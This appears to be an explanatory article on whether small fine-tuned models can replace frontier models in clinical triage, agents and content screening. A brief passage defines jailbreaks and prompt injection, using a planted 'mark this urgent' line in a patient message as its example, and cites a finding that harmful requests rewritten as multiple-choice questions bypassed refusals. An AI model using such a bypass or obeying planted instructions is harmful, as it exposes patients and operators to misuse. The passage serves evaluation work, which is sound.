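# Small fine-tuned domain models as substitutes for frontier models in safety-relevant deployments

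## The choice between a small domain model and a frontier model

A small domain model is a small language model that an organisation, or its supplier, has trained further for a single field or job. Small here means up to about 10 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 10 billion parameters fits on one graphics card, and the smallest models run on a phone. Some organisations use a small domain model in place of a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Frontier models usually run on the developer's servers, and customers reach them over the internet.

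Commercial arguments for replacing a frontier model with a small domain model are easy to find. *Small but mighty* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on a Financial Times article, describes a hedge fund that trained a model on its investment staff's workflows. The model made almost 30 per cent fewer errors than frontier models, allegedly at a fourteenth of the cost. But the starting models that CMS names, Kimi 2.6 and Qwen3-235B, have a trillion and 235 billion parameters, so their success is weak evidence about models that fit on one graphics card. Errors in healthcare could also harm patients, a more serious risk than a hedge fund's financial losses.

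A hypothetical clinic receives 20,000 patient messages a day (all figures here are illustrative). One per cent of them, 200 a day, are about urgent problems such as chest pain, a possible overdose or a feverish newborn, and they arrive mixed in with refill requests and thank-you notes. The clinic could send every message to a hosted frontier model with instructions to label it urgent or not. Or it could fine-tune a small model on old messages that its nurses have already labelled, and run that model on a server in the building. With either model, missing 10 per cent of the urgent messages would leave 20 patients a day waiting when they should not, and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the other 19,800 would give the nurses 990 false alarms a day.

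### Making a domain model

A developer first pretrains a network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download, reports that the training text contained trillions of tokens and that the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones.

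Instruction and safety training comes next. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and on feedback about its own. At this stage OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse illicit advice, to withstand attempts to talk them out of refusing, and to rank an operator's instructions above a user's. The released, safety-trained model that results is the base model. (Many papers use "base" for the pretrained model instead, which causes endless confusion.)

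The clinic then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples from the job. Each example pairs a message with its correct label, and training adjusts the weights to make that label more probable. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) fine-tuned eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 60 per cent of their 2,083 emergency cases (about 1,250), going through them three times on one server with four graphics cards. Building the original models had cost their developers enormously more than this. Triage cases contain no dangerous requests to train a model to refuse, so any refusals the finished model makes come from the model the clinic started with.

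Before installation, the clinic may quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead, at 4 bits. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, measured a drop from 146.3 to 43.0 gigabytes for a 72-billion-parameter model, enough for it to fit on one large accelerator card instead of two. Because quantisation rounds the weights, it can change individual decisions even when the average score barely moves. Installation is ordinary engineering. The clinic loads the weights, connects the inbox, and decides what each label triggers.

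Much fine-tuning of this kind uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where the rank r is small. In practice a constant also scales BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, under 1 per cent. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. For a whole model of 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives 0.70 billion trainable parameters at rank 256 on all layers, or about 44 million at rank 16. The company's experiments suggest that the clinic gives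 up little by using LoRA, since it learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it covered all the layers.

Freezing the base model's weights does not guarantee that its safety training survives fine-tuning. The correction, BA, applies to every input the model receives, including dangerous ones that never appeared in the clinic's data, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

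### Where the labels come from

The clinic can get the labelled messages it needs from people or from another model. Fine-tuning a small model on the outputs of a larger one is a form of distillation, with the larger model as teacher. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of label. Their triage labels were the urgency levels the emergency department had recorded for each patient. Their hospital data had no labels for which specialist a patient should see, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model from Anthropic, derive those from the discharge diagnoses.

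Distillation is quick, and a clinic could label a year of old messages with very little staff time. But it would have to send those messages to the hosted model, losing some of the privacy that running a model locally was meant to protect. The larger worry is that the small model would learn the hosted model's mistakes. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest real counterpart to the clinic example, using 2,000 text messages from American patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged each message, and 165 described a hazard. GPT-5.5, under instructions to put patient safety first, flagged 53 of the 165. A small model trained on those labels would learn to treat about two-thirds of the hazards as harmless, and a test scored against labels from GPT-5.5 would not reveal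 the problem.

Human labels also contain errors, but physicians or nurses can discuss disputed cases and correct the labels. Their errors are also not necessarily the same as the frontier model's.

### Deployments where the choice can hurt someone

A deployment is safety-relevant if an error, a leak or misuse of the system can hurt people. This includes systems that seem technically simple. The clinic's sorter produces one word per message, and a wrong word can leave a stroke patient waiting until morning. Someone deciding whether to live may write to a crisis chat service. Software that screens posts for threats or child abuse does harm when it misses them, and also when it removes a plea for help. If a security monitor labels a real intrusion as routine, the one analyst who could stop the intrusion may never look at it. Robots add the risk of hitting someone.

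European law is narrower. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that classify emergency calls, systems that triage emergency patients, and safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply. Since a 2026 amendment, the Act has defined a "safety component" as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. It is arguable whether sorting ordinary clinic messages counts as emergency triage, but the clinic's sorter is safety-relevant either way because the inbox receives messages from 200 urgent patients a day. Annex III does not mention model size, so replacing a large model with a small one does not change the system's legal class.

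### Four things to match

When people say a small model "matches" a frontier model, they nearly always mean that it scores as well on a task. Task performance is one of four properties the clinic would be replacing.

Reliability on the task means how often the model gets the label right and which way it errs when it is wrong. The direction of error matters a good deal in triage, so *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, a 2026 paper on sorting patient questions, reports missed high-acuity cases and under-triage (assigning too low an urgency) as well as accuracy.

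A second property is the refusal of harmful requests. This hardly matters for a sorter that can only output "urgent" or "not urgent", but it matters if the clinic lets the same model draft replies, because a patient might ask how many of the tablets in the cupboard would be fatal. A good replacement also avoids refusing harmless requests (over-refusal), since patients have legitimate reasons to ask about doses.

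Resistance to manipulation is a separate property, which matters when people deliberately try to get around the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model drop its refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model processes, such as a line in a patient's message telling the model to mark the message urgent. A model that refuses a plain request can still comply with a disguised one. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which harmful requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions systematically bypassed refusals.

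The last property comes from the hosting service rather than the model. A company that hosts a frontier model can run safeguards around it, which customers get by default. These often include guard models, which label inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. The host can also add protections after an incident or cut off an abusive user. A downloaded model comes with none of this. In its model card, OpenAI tells businesses that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its hosted service, and it acknowledges that it cannot revoke access to weights once it has released them. The clinic can run its own guard model. OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* describes two downloadable models that classify content against a policy the operator supplies. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to classify unsafe content,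 so it is itself a small domain model that also needs testing.

Success on one of these properties is poor evidence about the others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions. Its accuracy rose from 86 to 91 per cent, while the share of its answers to harmful prompts that Llama Guard rated harmful rose from 7 to 36 per cent. Part of that second rise is probably spurious, because models trained to answer with a single letter tended to answer harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. When the same team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 58 to 73 per cent, but the harmful share fell from 27 to 8 per cent. The task scores alone would not have shown that safety moved in opposite directions in the two models.

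Frontier models can fail in the opposite way. Basu and colleagues tested three from companies that invest heavily in refusals and safeguards. Of the 165 hazards in the patient messages, GPT-5.5 found 53, Claude Opus 4.7 found 49, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 3. Newer models have since overtaken all three and may do better, but the clinic could not have inferred how these three would perform on this task from their reputation.

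### A question about one job

Whether a small model is as good as a frontier model depends on the task. In the emergency-department study, fine-tuned small models beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 at assigning the exact triage level but did worse at diagnosing the same patients. The clinic only needs to decide whether the small model is close enough to the frontier model on the clinic's own task, given what else the small model offers.

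Statisticians call this a question of non-inferiority. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the test for a candidate model that is cheaper or simpler than a reference model. Let d be the candidate's performance minus the reference's, and let Δ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as acceptable. The test starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse:

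H₀: d ≤ −Δ

The candidate passes only if the data reject that assumption, meaning the lower confidence bound for d lies above −Δ. A small or noisy test therefore rightly counts against the replacement. The clinic has to set Δ before it sees any results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) adds that Δ should be smaller where a wrong action is much worse than a human review.

The choice of what to measure matters at least as much as the margin. Suppose the clinic allows a loss of 2 percentage points in overall accuracy. Only 1 per cent of messages are urgent, so a model that labels every message "not urgent" is 99 per cent accurate. It would fall within the margin of a perfect reference while finding none of the 200 patients. The clinic should set the margin on sensitivity, the share of urgent messages that the model finds, where 2 points means four more missed patients a day. It also needs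 a limit on false alarms, or a model that flags everything would pass. Lazem and Teahan found a similar problem after setting a 5 per cent limit on disagreement between compressed models and their originals. Overall disagreement stayed within the limit, but it reached 17.4 per cent among the findings that one medical model rejected.

They also point out a limit of comparing one model with another, which is that a decision that was wrong in the original model and survives compression is still wrong. So the clinic needs to compare both models with its nurses' or physicians' judgements, and it needs a minimum standard that does not depend on the frontier model. Basu and colleagues set one in advance for sorting without a physician, which required finding at least 80 per cent of hazards and leaving at least 80 per cent of harmless messages alone. No tool or combination they tried met it. A small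 model could have proved non-inferior to GPT-5.5 on those messages and still missed about two hazards in three, in which case the clinic should not let either model sort the inbox unassisted.

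## Jobs on which a narrow model matches a frontier model

Small fine-tuned models do best on narrow jobs. This fits the emergency-department results, where they beat frontier models at assigning one of a handful of triage levels but did worse at diagnosis, which has many more possible answers. Before training a model, the clinic can judge how narrow its job is by looking at the answers the model must give, the messages it will receive, the labels the clinic's nurses have already produced, and how much of the job depends on unpublished knowledge.

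### Judging whether a job is narrow

A short, fixed list of possible answers makes a job easier to learn and much easier to check. The clinic's sorter has two possible answers. Drafting replies to patients from the same inbox is a much broader job because it has no such list.

Restricting a model to a closed list of answers prevents malformed output, but the model can still choose the wrong answer from the list. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested nine models in a working home-automation system and included requests for devices that the building did not have. The models issued 70 commands in response to these requests, and 53 named a real device that the user had not asked for. Restricting the models to valid device names would not have blocked those 53. The clinic's list probably needs a third answer, such as "a nurse should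 read this", with examples of it in the training data.

The inputs also have to stay similar over time, because a fine-tuned model learns from past messages. The clinic can check this by training on messages through June, for example, and testing on messages from July onwards. If the model does much worse on the later messages than on June messages it did not train on, the inbox is changing too fast. Flu season, a popular new drug or a redesigned contact form could each cause this.

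*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for fine-tuning a small model. The emergency-department team managed with about 1,250, so 10,000 is not a minimum. For the clinic, the number of urgent examples matters, not the total. Ten thousand messages arrive in half a day, but only about 100 of them are urgent. Collecting 10,000 urgent examples would take 50 days of messages, and the nurses would have to have labelled every one.

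Unpublished knowledge matters because a frontier model's main advantage is the amount of public text it has learned from, which helps less where the right answer depends on an organisation's own standards. The clinic can measure this too, by having its nurses write the best instructions they can, giving those instructions to a frontier model, and counting the errors that remain. If few remain, fine-tuning can improve accuracy only a little. If many remain, and the nurses agree with one another about the right answers, then their labels contain information that their instructions left out. The clinic's job would probably fall in between, since textbooks cover the signs of a stroke but not which messages these nurses want to see within the hour.

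### Investors' judgement at Bridgewater

The hedge fund in the CMS note is Bridgewater, and its project is a good example of a job that depends on unpublished judgement. A Bridgewater team described the project in June 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. The team used a training service that Thinking Machines sells.

The model had to do six document-filtering tasks. Three were yes-or-no judgements about whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps to answer a given question. The fourth was to separate purely recurring documents from those that also contain new analysis, and to find the last page of the new material. The other two were to find where the boilerplate begins in a document and in an email. Bridgewater's investors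 find these tasks trivial but have trouble explaining how they do them.

Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50 per cent accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised this to the mid-70s. Part of the gain came from splitting "relevant" news into interesting and uninteresting. For example, a small company's stock-market debut is financial news but is of no use to an investor who follows whole economies. Automatic methods for improving the prompts did not raise accuracy further. The best frontier model reached 78.2 per cent, just short of the 80 per cent the investors required before relying on a system.

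The fine-tuned model was 84.7 per cent accurate, compared with 78.2 per cent for the frontier model, so it made 29.8 per cent fewer errors. The frontier model also cost 13.8 times as much per task to run.

The starting model scored 44.8 per cent. A standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, raised its score to 73.5 per cent, still below the best frontier model. Three changes to the training method produced the rest of the improvement, and leaving out any one of them lowered the score to between 72 and 75 per cent.

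Bridgewater first bought its labels from outside vendors, and many were wrong. The team trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent its investors only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. A clinic could likewise have its nurses check only the disagreements, although this method misses any wrong label the model has learned to repeat. Bridgewater's version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* credits the result to "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text".

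This is good evidence that a model trained on private labels can beat a frontier model, but the model here was Qwen3-235B, which is far from small. The two firms also ran the test themselves. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* cautions that the comparison was not independent, because both firms have a clear interest in selling their products.

### Naming relations in text

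Better evidence about size comes from Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, who fine-tuned five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model received a sentence with two names marked in it and had to choose the relation between them, such as founder or birthplace, from a fixed list. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the relations a model reports that are right) with recall R (the share of true relations that it finds):

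F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 3 billion and half a billion parameters, averaged 0.844 and 0.828 across seven datasets of general text. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.662. But the fine-tuned models had two worked examples in each prompt, and the frontier models had none.

Christou and Tsoumakas also compared the fine-tuned and frontier models with no examples in any prompt. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained and tested this way scored 0.821 and beat both frontier models on all seven datasets. The advantage was small or absent below 1 billion parameters. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.714, only two points above GPT-5.4, and a 360-million-parameter model scored 0.527, well below it.

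RoBERTa, an older text classifier with 125 million parameters, did about as well, averaging 0.826 after training on the same datasets. The advantage over the frontier models evidently came from training on the task rather than from anything special about small language models. The clinic should try a plain classifier like RoBERTa before it fine-tunes a language model, since a classifier can only output a label.

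Fine-tuning can also fail outright. Of the 30 models that Christou and Tsoumakas produced, one scored zero because it wrote out its reasoning instead of a label. Another scored 0.277 because it answered with labels from the wrong dataset. Both had 3 billion parameters, and the same base models worked well when training and testing included two examples.

### Materials science and the limits of small size

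Some jobs have fixed answers but require a lot of knowledge. For *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 330 multiple-choice problems from current materials research, most of which ask what an experiment found. They then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and its score rose from 36.7 to 55.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model they tested, scored 53.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 48.9 to 58.4), so the two were level.

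This training was much larger than the clinic's. The model was first pretrained further on 10.9 billion tokens, mostly from 2.1 million research papers, and then trained on 133,000 instruction examples. The last stage used a copy of the model with access to the relevant evidence to train a version without it. Performance outside materials science held up. The average on six general tests rose from 79.0 to 79.8 per cent, although the score on one of them fell by 2.3 points.

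Chen and colleagues kept the test problems out of the training data, but they wrote the test and designed the training to address the weaknesses it had exposed. Some of the gain may also come from caution rather than knowledge, because the scoring gives half marks for an incomplete answer and none for an answer that includes a wrong option. The trained model chose every correct option but also at least one wrong one on 5 per cent of the multiple-answer problems, against 19 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

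The team tried similar training on a 0.8-billion-parameter model, and its best version scored 20.5 per cent. Training did not make up for size on a job that needs wide knowledge as well as a fixed answer format.

### Steps inside an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling other programs as it goes. Belcak and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, argue that most of these steps are narrow. Developers use long instructions and strict output formats to restrict a general model to a few small operations, which it repeats. The researchers argue that a small model fine-tuned on those operations would be capable enough, easier to adapt and 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve. To get training data, a developer can log the agent's calls to the large model, remove personal details and group similar calls, then fine-tune a small model for each group.

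BestHub's *Why Small Language Models Will Dominate Agentic AI by 2025* summarises estimates by NVIDIA's Peter Belcak and his colleagues for three open-source agents. Small models could take over up to 60 per cent of the uses of MetaGPT, which writes software, about 40 per cent of the uses of Open Operator, and about 70 per cent of the repetitive clicking in Cradle, which operates on-screen interfaces. Nobody had yet made these replacements, and Belcak calls the work a position piece in a talk published as Arize's *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*.

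Belcak and colleagues argue that a larger model of the same generation won't necessarily do every step of an agent's work better, even if it understands language better. They say that studies of model size leave out fine-tuning, and that agents break work into steps too simple for the extra understanding to matter. Two teams have since tested how simple the steps are.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open models and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, on 30 artificial tasks at six levels of difficulty. The best open model, with 26 billion parameters, passed 60.0 per cent of its runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6 per cent, but both models' pass rates varied widely by level. On tasks with a single tool call, the open model passed every run and GPT-5 passed 97.8 per cent. On long planning tasks, the open model passed none and GPT-5 passed 10.2 per cent, which is too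 few to be useful. Models of 3 and 4 billion parameters were reliable at the two easiest levels, meaning that the lower confidence bound on their pass rate was above 80 per cent. No open model met that standard once a task required two tool calls in sequence. *TinyLLM* (2025) similarly found that models under 3 billion parameters can handle tool calls, except at the very smallest sizes.

Kasnesis and colleagues ran the more realistic test, with 280 cases from two real buildings. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right at each step. The first results column shows the best score by any model under 10 billion parameters.

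| Step | Best under 10 billion | Gemma 4, 26 billion | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request into one of four types | 91.7 | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| Label the action requested | 96.4 | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| Choose devices and commands | 81.9 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | 52.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Write the code for it | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

The small models performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 only on the first two steps, which are the two with a short list of labels. Those comparisons use only 36 and 28 cases. Kasnesis and colleagues describe the 26-billion-parameter model as statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 5 on everything except writing code, but finding no significant difference does not show non-inferiority. In choosing devices and commands, Sonnet 5 was right and the smaller model wrong on five of the 116 cases, and the reverse never happened.

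The team then tested the models in one live installation, where a single person judged the results. When Sonnet 5 did only the planning and code-writing, 39 of 43 requests succeeded, the same number as when it did everything, at 28 per cent of the cost. When everything ran locally, 35 succeeded. Neither this team nor Karmakar and Chatterjee fine-tuned their models, so small models trained for each step might do better. The evidence so far supports Belcak and colleagues on labelling and single tool calls, but goes against them on planning and unfamiliar code. In the Arize talk, Belcak advises keeping a strong general model for deciding and planning.

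### Objections to the comparisons

Frontier models may lose some of these comparisons because nobody prompted them properly. Christou and Tsoumakas treated the models equally in the no-examples test, but they never gave GPT-5.4 good examples and left it at its default setting, with no extended reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model led GPT-5.4 by only 13 points in that test, and better prompting could plausibly remove much of that lead, since expert instructions alone added about 25 points to the frontier models' accuracy at Bridgewater. The Bridgewater result is less open to this objection because the frontier models had those instructions and still lost. A fair comparison would give the frontier model the organisation's written guidance and some of the labelled examples.

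The test data may also resemble the training data too closely. In Christou and Tsoumakas's dataset of biographical sentences, about 23 per cent of the test examples also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing them lowered the best fine-tuned model's score by 0.014 from 0.917 and GPT-5.4's by 0.012 from 0.832, so the gap barely changed. GPT-4o labelled their fiction dataset, so a model trained on it partly learns GPT-4o's habits. Some resemblance is legitimate, because the clinic only needs a model that is good at its own inbox. But it still has to remove duplicates, keep each patient's messages entirely in either the training set or the test set, and test on messages from later dates.

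Rare cases are not in themselves a reason to prefer a frontier model. On the fiction dataset, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 when every case counted equally but 0.42 when every relation counted equally, which gives rare relations as much weight as common ones. Labels outside the dataset's official list caused much of that drop, and without them the second score was 0.68. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than the fine-tuned model on all three measures.

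The kind of error matters more to the clinic. Christou and Tsoumakas found that models under 1 billion parameters tended to answer "no relation" when a sentence only implied one. The equivalent in the clinic would be marking a message as not urgent because it never mentions a stroke, even though the sender describes a heavy arm and words that keep coming out wrong. In an extreme case from Kasnesis and colleagues, the smallest model returned an empty list of commands for all 116 device requests, and so got credit for correctly declining the 39 impossible ones. Another small model issued commands on 87 per cent of the impossible requests. Detecting either problem requires a separate count of errors on the cases that matter.

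The last objection is that the next general model will overtake the specialised one. This does happen, and Chen and colleagues note that several specialised models trail general ones on an earlier materials-science test. The Bridgewater team replies that GPT-5.4 cost 43 per cent more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate on its tasks. A single version change is weak evidence, and general models have improved a great deal since June 2026. The reasoning behind the reply is sounder, since a new general model will not have learned judgements that exist only in Bridgewater's private labels. The materials model lacks this protection because it learned mostly from published papers, which any developer can use. It also led GPT-6 Astra by only 1.7 points.

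Being overtaken by a better open model is also less of a problem than it sounds, because the clinic can fine-tune the new model on the same labelled data. Christou and Tsoumakas needed at most 22 hours on one consumer graphics card to fine-tune each of their 3-billion-parameter models. The clinic would have to repeat its tests each time, and it should also test the newest frontier model. If that model found 5 per cent more of the urgent messages, the clinic would miss ten more patients a day by keeping its own model.

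## Results in clinical work, content screening and security monitoring

The evidence on small domain models is thinner and more mixed in clinical work, content screening and security monitoring than in document classification or relation extraction. Few tests compare a small domain model with a current frontier model on the same cases, so the significance of a small model's win depends heavily on which model it beat.

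### Clinical work

A clinical model might take a patient's message and return an urgency level, or take a chest X-ray and return the name of a disease, a box around the suspicious area or a written report. The worst error is usually missing a serious problem.

Exam scores are a poor guide to how models perform in clinical work. Ming Hu, Cheng Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Sage-Med*, tested 68 models that read text and images. The models averaged 68.9 per cent on eight tests of medical text, several of them exams, but only 32.0 per cent on tests that follow a whole clinical case through several decisions.

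In the same study, 22 medical models scored lower on average than 29 general ones on 43 of 45 public tests. That comparison is rather unfair, because the medical models include BiomedGPT, with under 0.2 billion parameters, while the general ones include GPT-6.2 Sol, a current frontier model. Pairs of similar size better show what medical training adds. The medical model Hulu-Med-30B averaged 56.2 per cent and the general Qwen3.5-35B averaged 58.2; both use 3 billion parameters per token. Another medical model, ClinFusion-32B, beat a general Qwen model of its own size by 57.3 to 53.9, but that Qwen model was a generation older. The team concludes that medical training brings smaller gains than one new generation of general models. The largest Hulu-Med model, with 235 billion parameters, averaged 59.8 per cent, against 71.5 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

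The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5, one of Google's medical models, comes close to a frontier model on a narrow task. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tests models on clinical laboratory reports and scores them by macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes). MedGemma 1.5 scored 85, and Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's frontier model, scored 90. But Gemma 3, a general model of the same size as MedGemma 1.5, scored 83, so medical training can account for only about two points. Among the 27-billion-parameter models, the general one scored 89 and the medical one scored 69.

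The best result for a medical model comes from Sage-Med-Preview, the *Sage-Med* team's own model, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. It was tested on nine tasks, including staging throat cancer from MRI scans and finding pneumonia on X-rays, from hospitals whose data was not used to train it. It averaged 57.7 per cent, compared with 51.2 for GPT-6.2 Sol. The model it started from scored no more than 43.0, so the medical training helped.

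Sage-Med-Preview had one of its larger leads in classifying ear diseases, but it was right only 41.4 per cent of the time, against 23.0 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, and no clinic could rely on either. On a public test of locating findings in images, GPT-6.2 Sol led by 64.3 to 30.7. The team that built the model also built the hospital tests, and it left the other newest frontier models out of the hospital comparison. The first stage of training alone used 83.8 million records, which puts the method out of reach of an ordinary clinic.

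### Ranking a doctor's inbox

Fine-tuning on the task itself takes far less data. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, gave models two patient messages at a time and asked which was more urgent. In two of their three datasets, each message came with a health record. Comparing every pair and counting each message's wins sorts an inbox by urgency. The worst error is to leave an urgent message at the bottom, so the researchers scored the sorted inbox with a standard ranking metric and subtracted the score of the same inbox in reverse order.

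On pairs of real messages from an American hospital, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 68 to 74 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On medical questions from Reddit, another fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reached 85 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Neither test included a proprietary frontier model. The hospital's messages had to stay on a secure machine with no internet connection, which ruled out hosted models for that test.

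The labels weaken the result a little. For the hospital and Reddit messages, a language model inferred urgency from the clinician's reply, so a patient whom the clinician sent to the emergency department counted as most urgent. For the remaining set, nurses and physicians compared the messages directly, and fine-tuning helped much less. One 8-billion-parameter model rose from 68 to 71 per cent and the other fell from 67 to 64. That set had only 30 messages to train on, which may fully explain the difference. But some of the larger gains on the hospital and Reddit messages may have come from learning how a language model assigns labels.

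The method suits a single doctor's inbox better than a whole clinic's. Thirty messages make 435 pairs, while the clinic's 20,000 daily messages would make about 200 million.

### A medical model that knew less about medical words

Fine-tuning on general medical text does not always improve a model's performance on clinical tasks. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. When asked to pick the definition of a term in a hospital note from five options, the general model scored 76.1 per cent and the medical model 74.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. When asked whether a term in a note was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand, the general model scored 58.8 per cent and the medical model 53.1, compared with 50 for guessing.

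In the second task, the medical model missed 368 questions that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary term jargon. It also tended to be overconfident, meaning that its high-confidence answers were right less often than the confidence implied. If a clinic passed only low-confidence messages to a nurse, an overconfident model would send the nurse too few.

Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal part of the two models contributed to the answers. Mostly the same parts held the knowledge of jargon in both models, but the medical model relied more on a few that favoured the answer "jargon". Reweighting the parts closed the gap with the general model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have distorted how the medical model used its knowledge rather than erased that knowledge. The study covers one pair of models, and its tasks are quite different from triage.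 It is still a good reason for the clinic to test a medical model against the general model it came from before assuming the medical one is better.

### How a guard model screens content

Many guard models are language models fine-tuned to answer a message or a conversation with a fixed word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Software can read the probability p that the model gives to each word and turn the two into a score:

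s = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

The operator flags the message if s is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms.

In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) describe two guard models that they built at Exstill, a chip company. The models label a message safe, controversial or unsafe, identify the kind of harm from a list of thirteen, and record whether the assistant refused. For a long reply, the guard can repeat the check every few hundred tokens and stop the reply partway through.

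Unlike the guards above, which learned their categories in training, some guards take the operator's rules as input with each message. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard that is given the full policy, a question about the policy and the post. It scores the post for each kind of harm, and the post passes only if every score is below 0.5.

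### Misses and false alarms

Which error is worse depends on what the platform is screening for, since missing a threat and removing a plea for help can both do harm. False alarms also add up quickly because most messages are harmless. *ExpGuard* (2026) therefore reports the share of harmful prompts that guard models catch at a fixed rate of false alarms. Aegis-Guard-D, with 7 billion parameters, caught 75.4 per cent of harmful prompts in specialised fields when it could wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones, and 43.5 per cent when the limit was 1 per cent.

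*Safety-Flag* (Yibo Hu, 2026) tested four guard models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and six general models on the same items, about half of them harmful. All four guard models had false-alarm rates below the general models' average of 32.9 per cent. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm.

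The general models in the comparison were also weak. Five of the six had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one flagged 85 per cent of harmless items, which raised the average. GPT-5.4 mini, a small hosted model that Hu ran for reference on a slightly wider set of items, wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent and missed 19.4 per cent. The study supports using a guard over an untuned model of similar size, but it doesn't show whether a guard matches a frontier model.

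Hu also gives a simple way to weigh the two errors. Let π be the share of messages that are harmful, FA the false-alarm rate and Miss the miss rate, and let a miss be λ times as bad as a false alarm. The average cost of screening a message is:

R = (1 − π) FA + π λ Miss

OLMo-2-7B misses 54.1 per cent of harmful items and wrongly flags 9.8 per cent of harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B misses only 8.7 per cent of harmful items but wrongly flags 18.6 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 per cent of messages are harmful and a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo has the lower expected loss until λ reaches about 19. Most people would put λ well above 19 for threats of violence or for the clinic's urgent messages. An operator who never chooses a value for λ could easily end up with OLMo, which misses more than half of harmful items.

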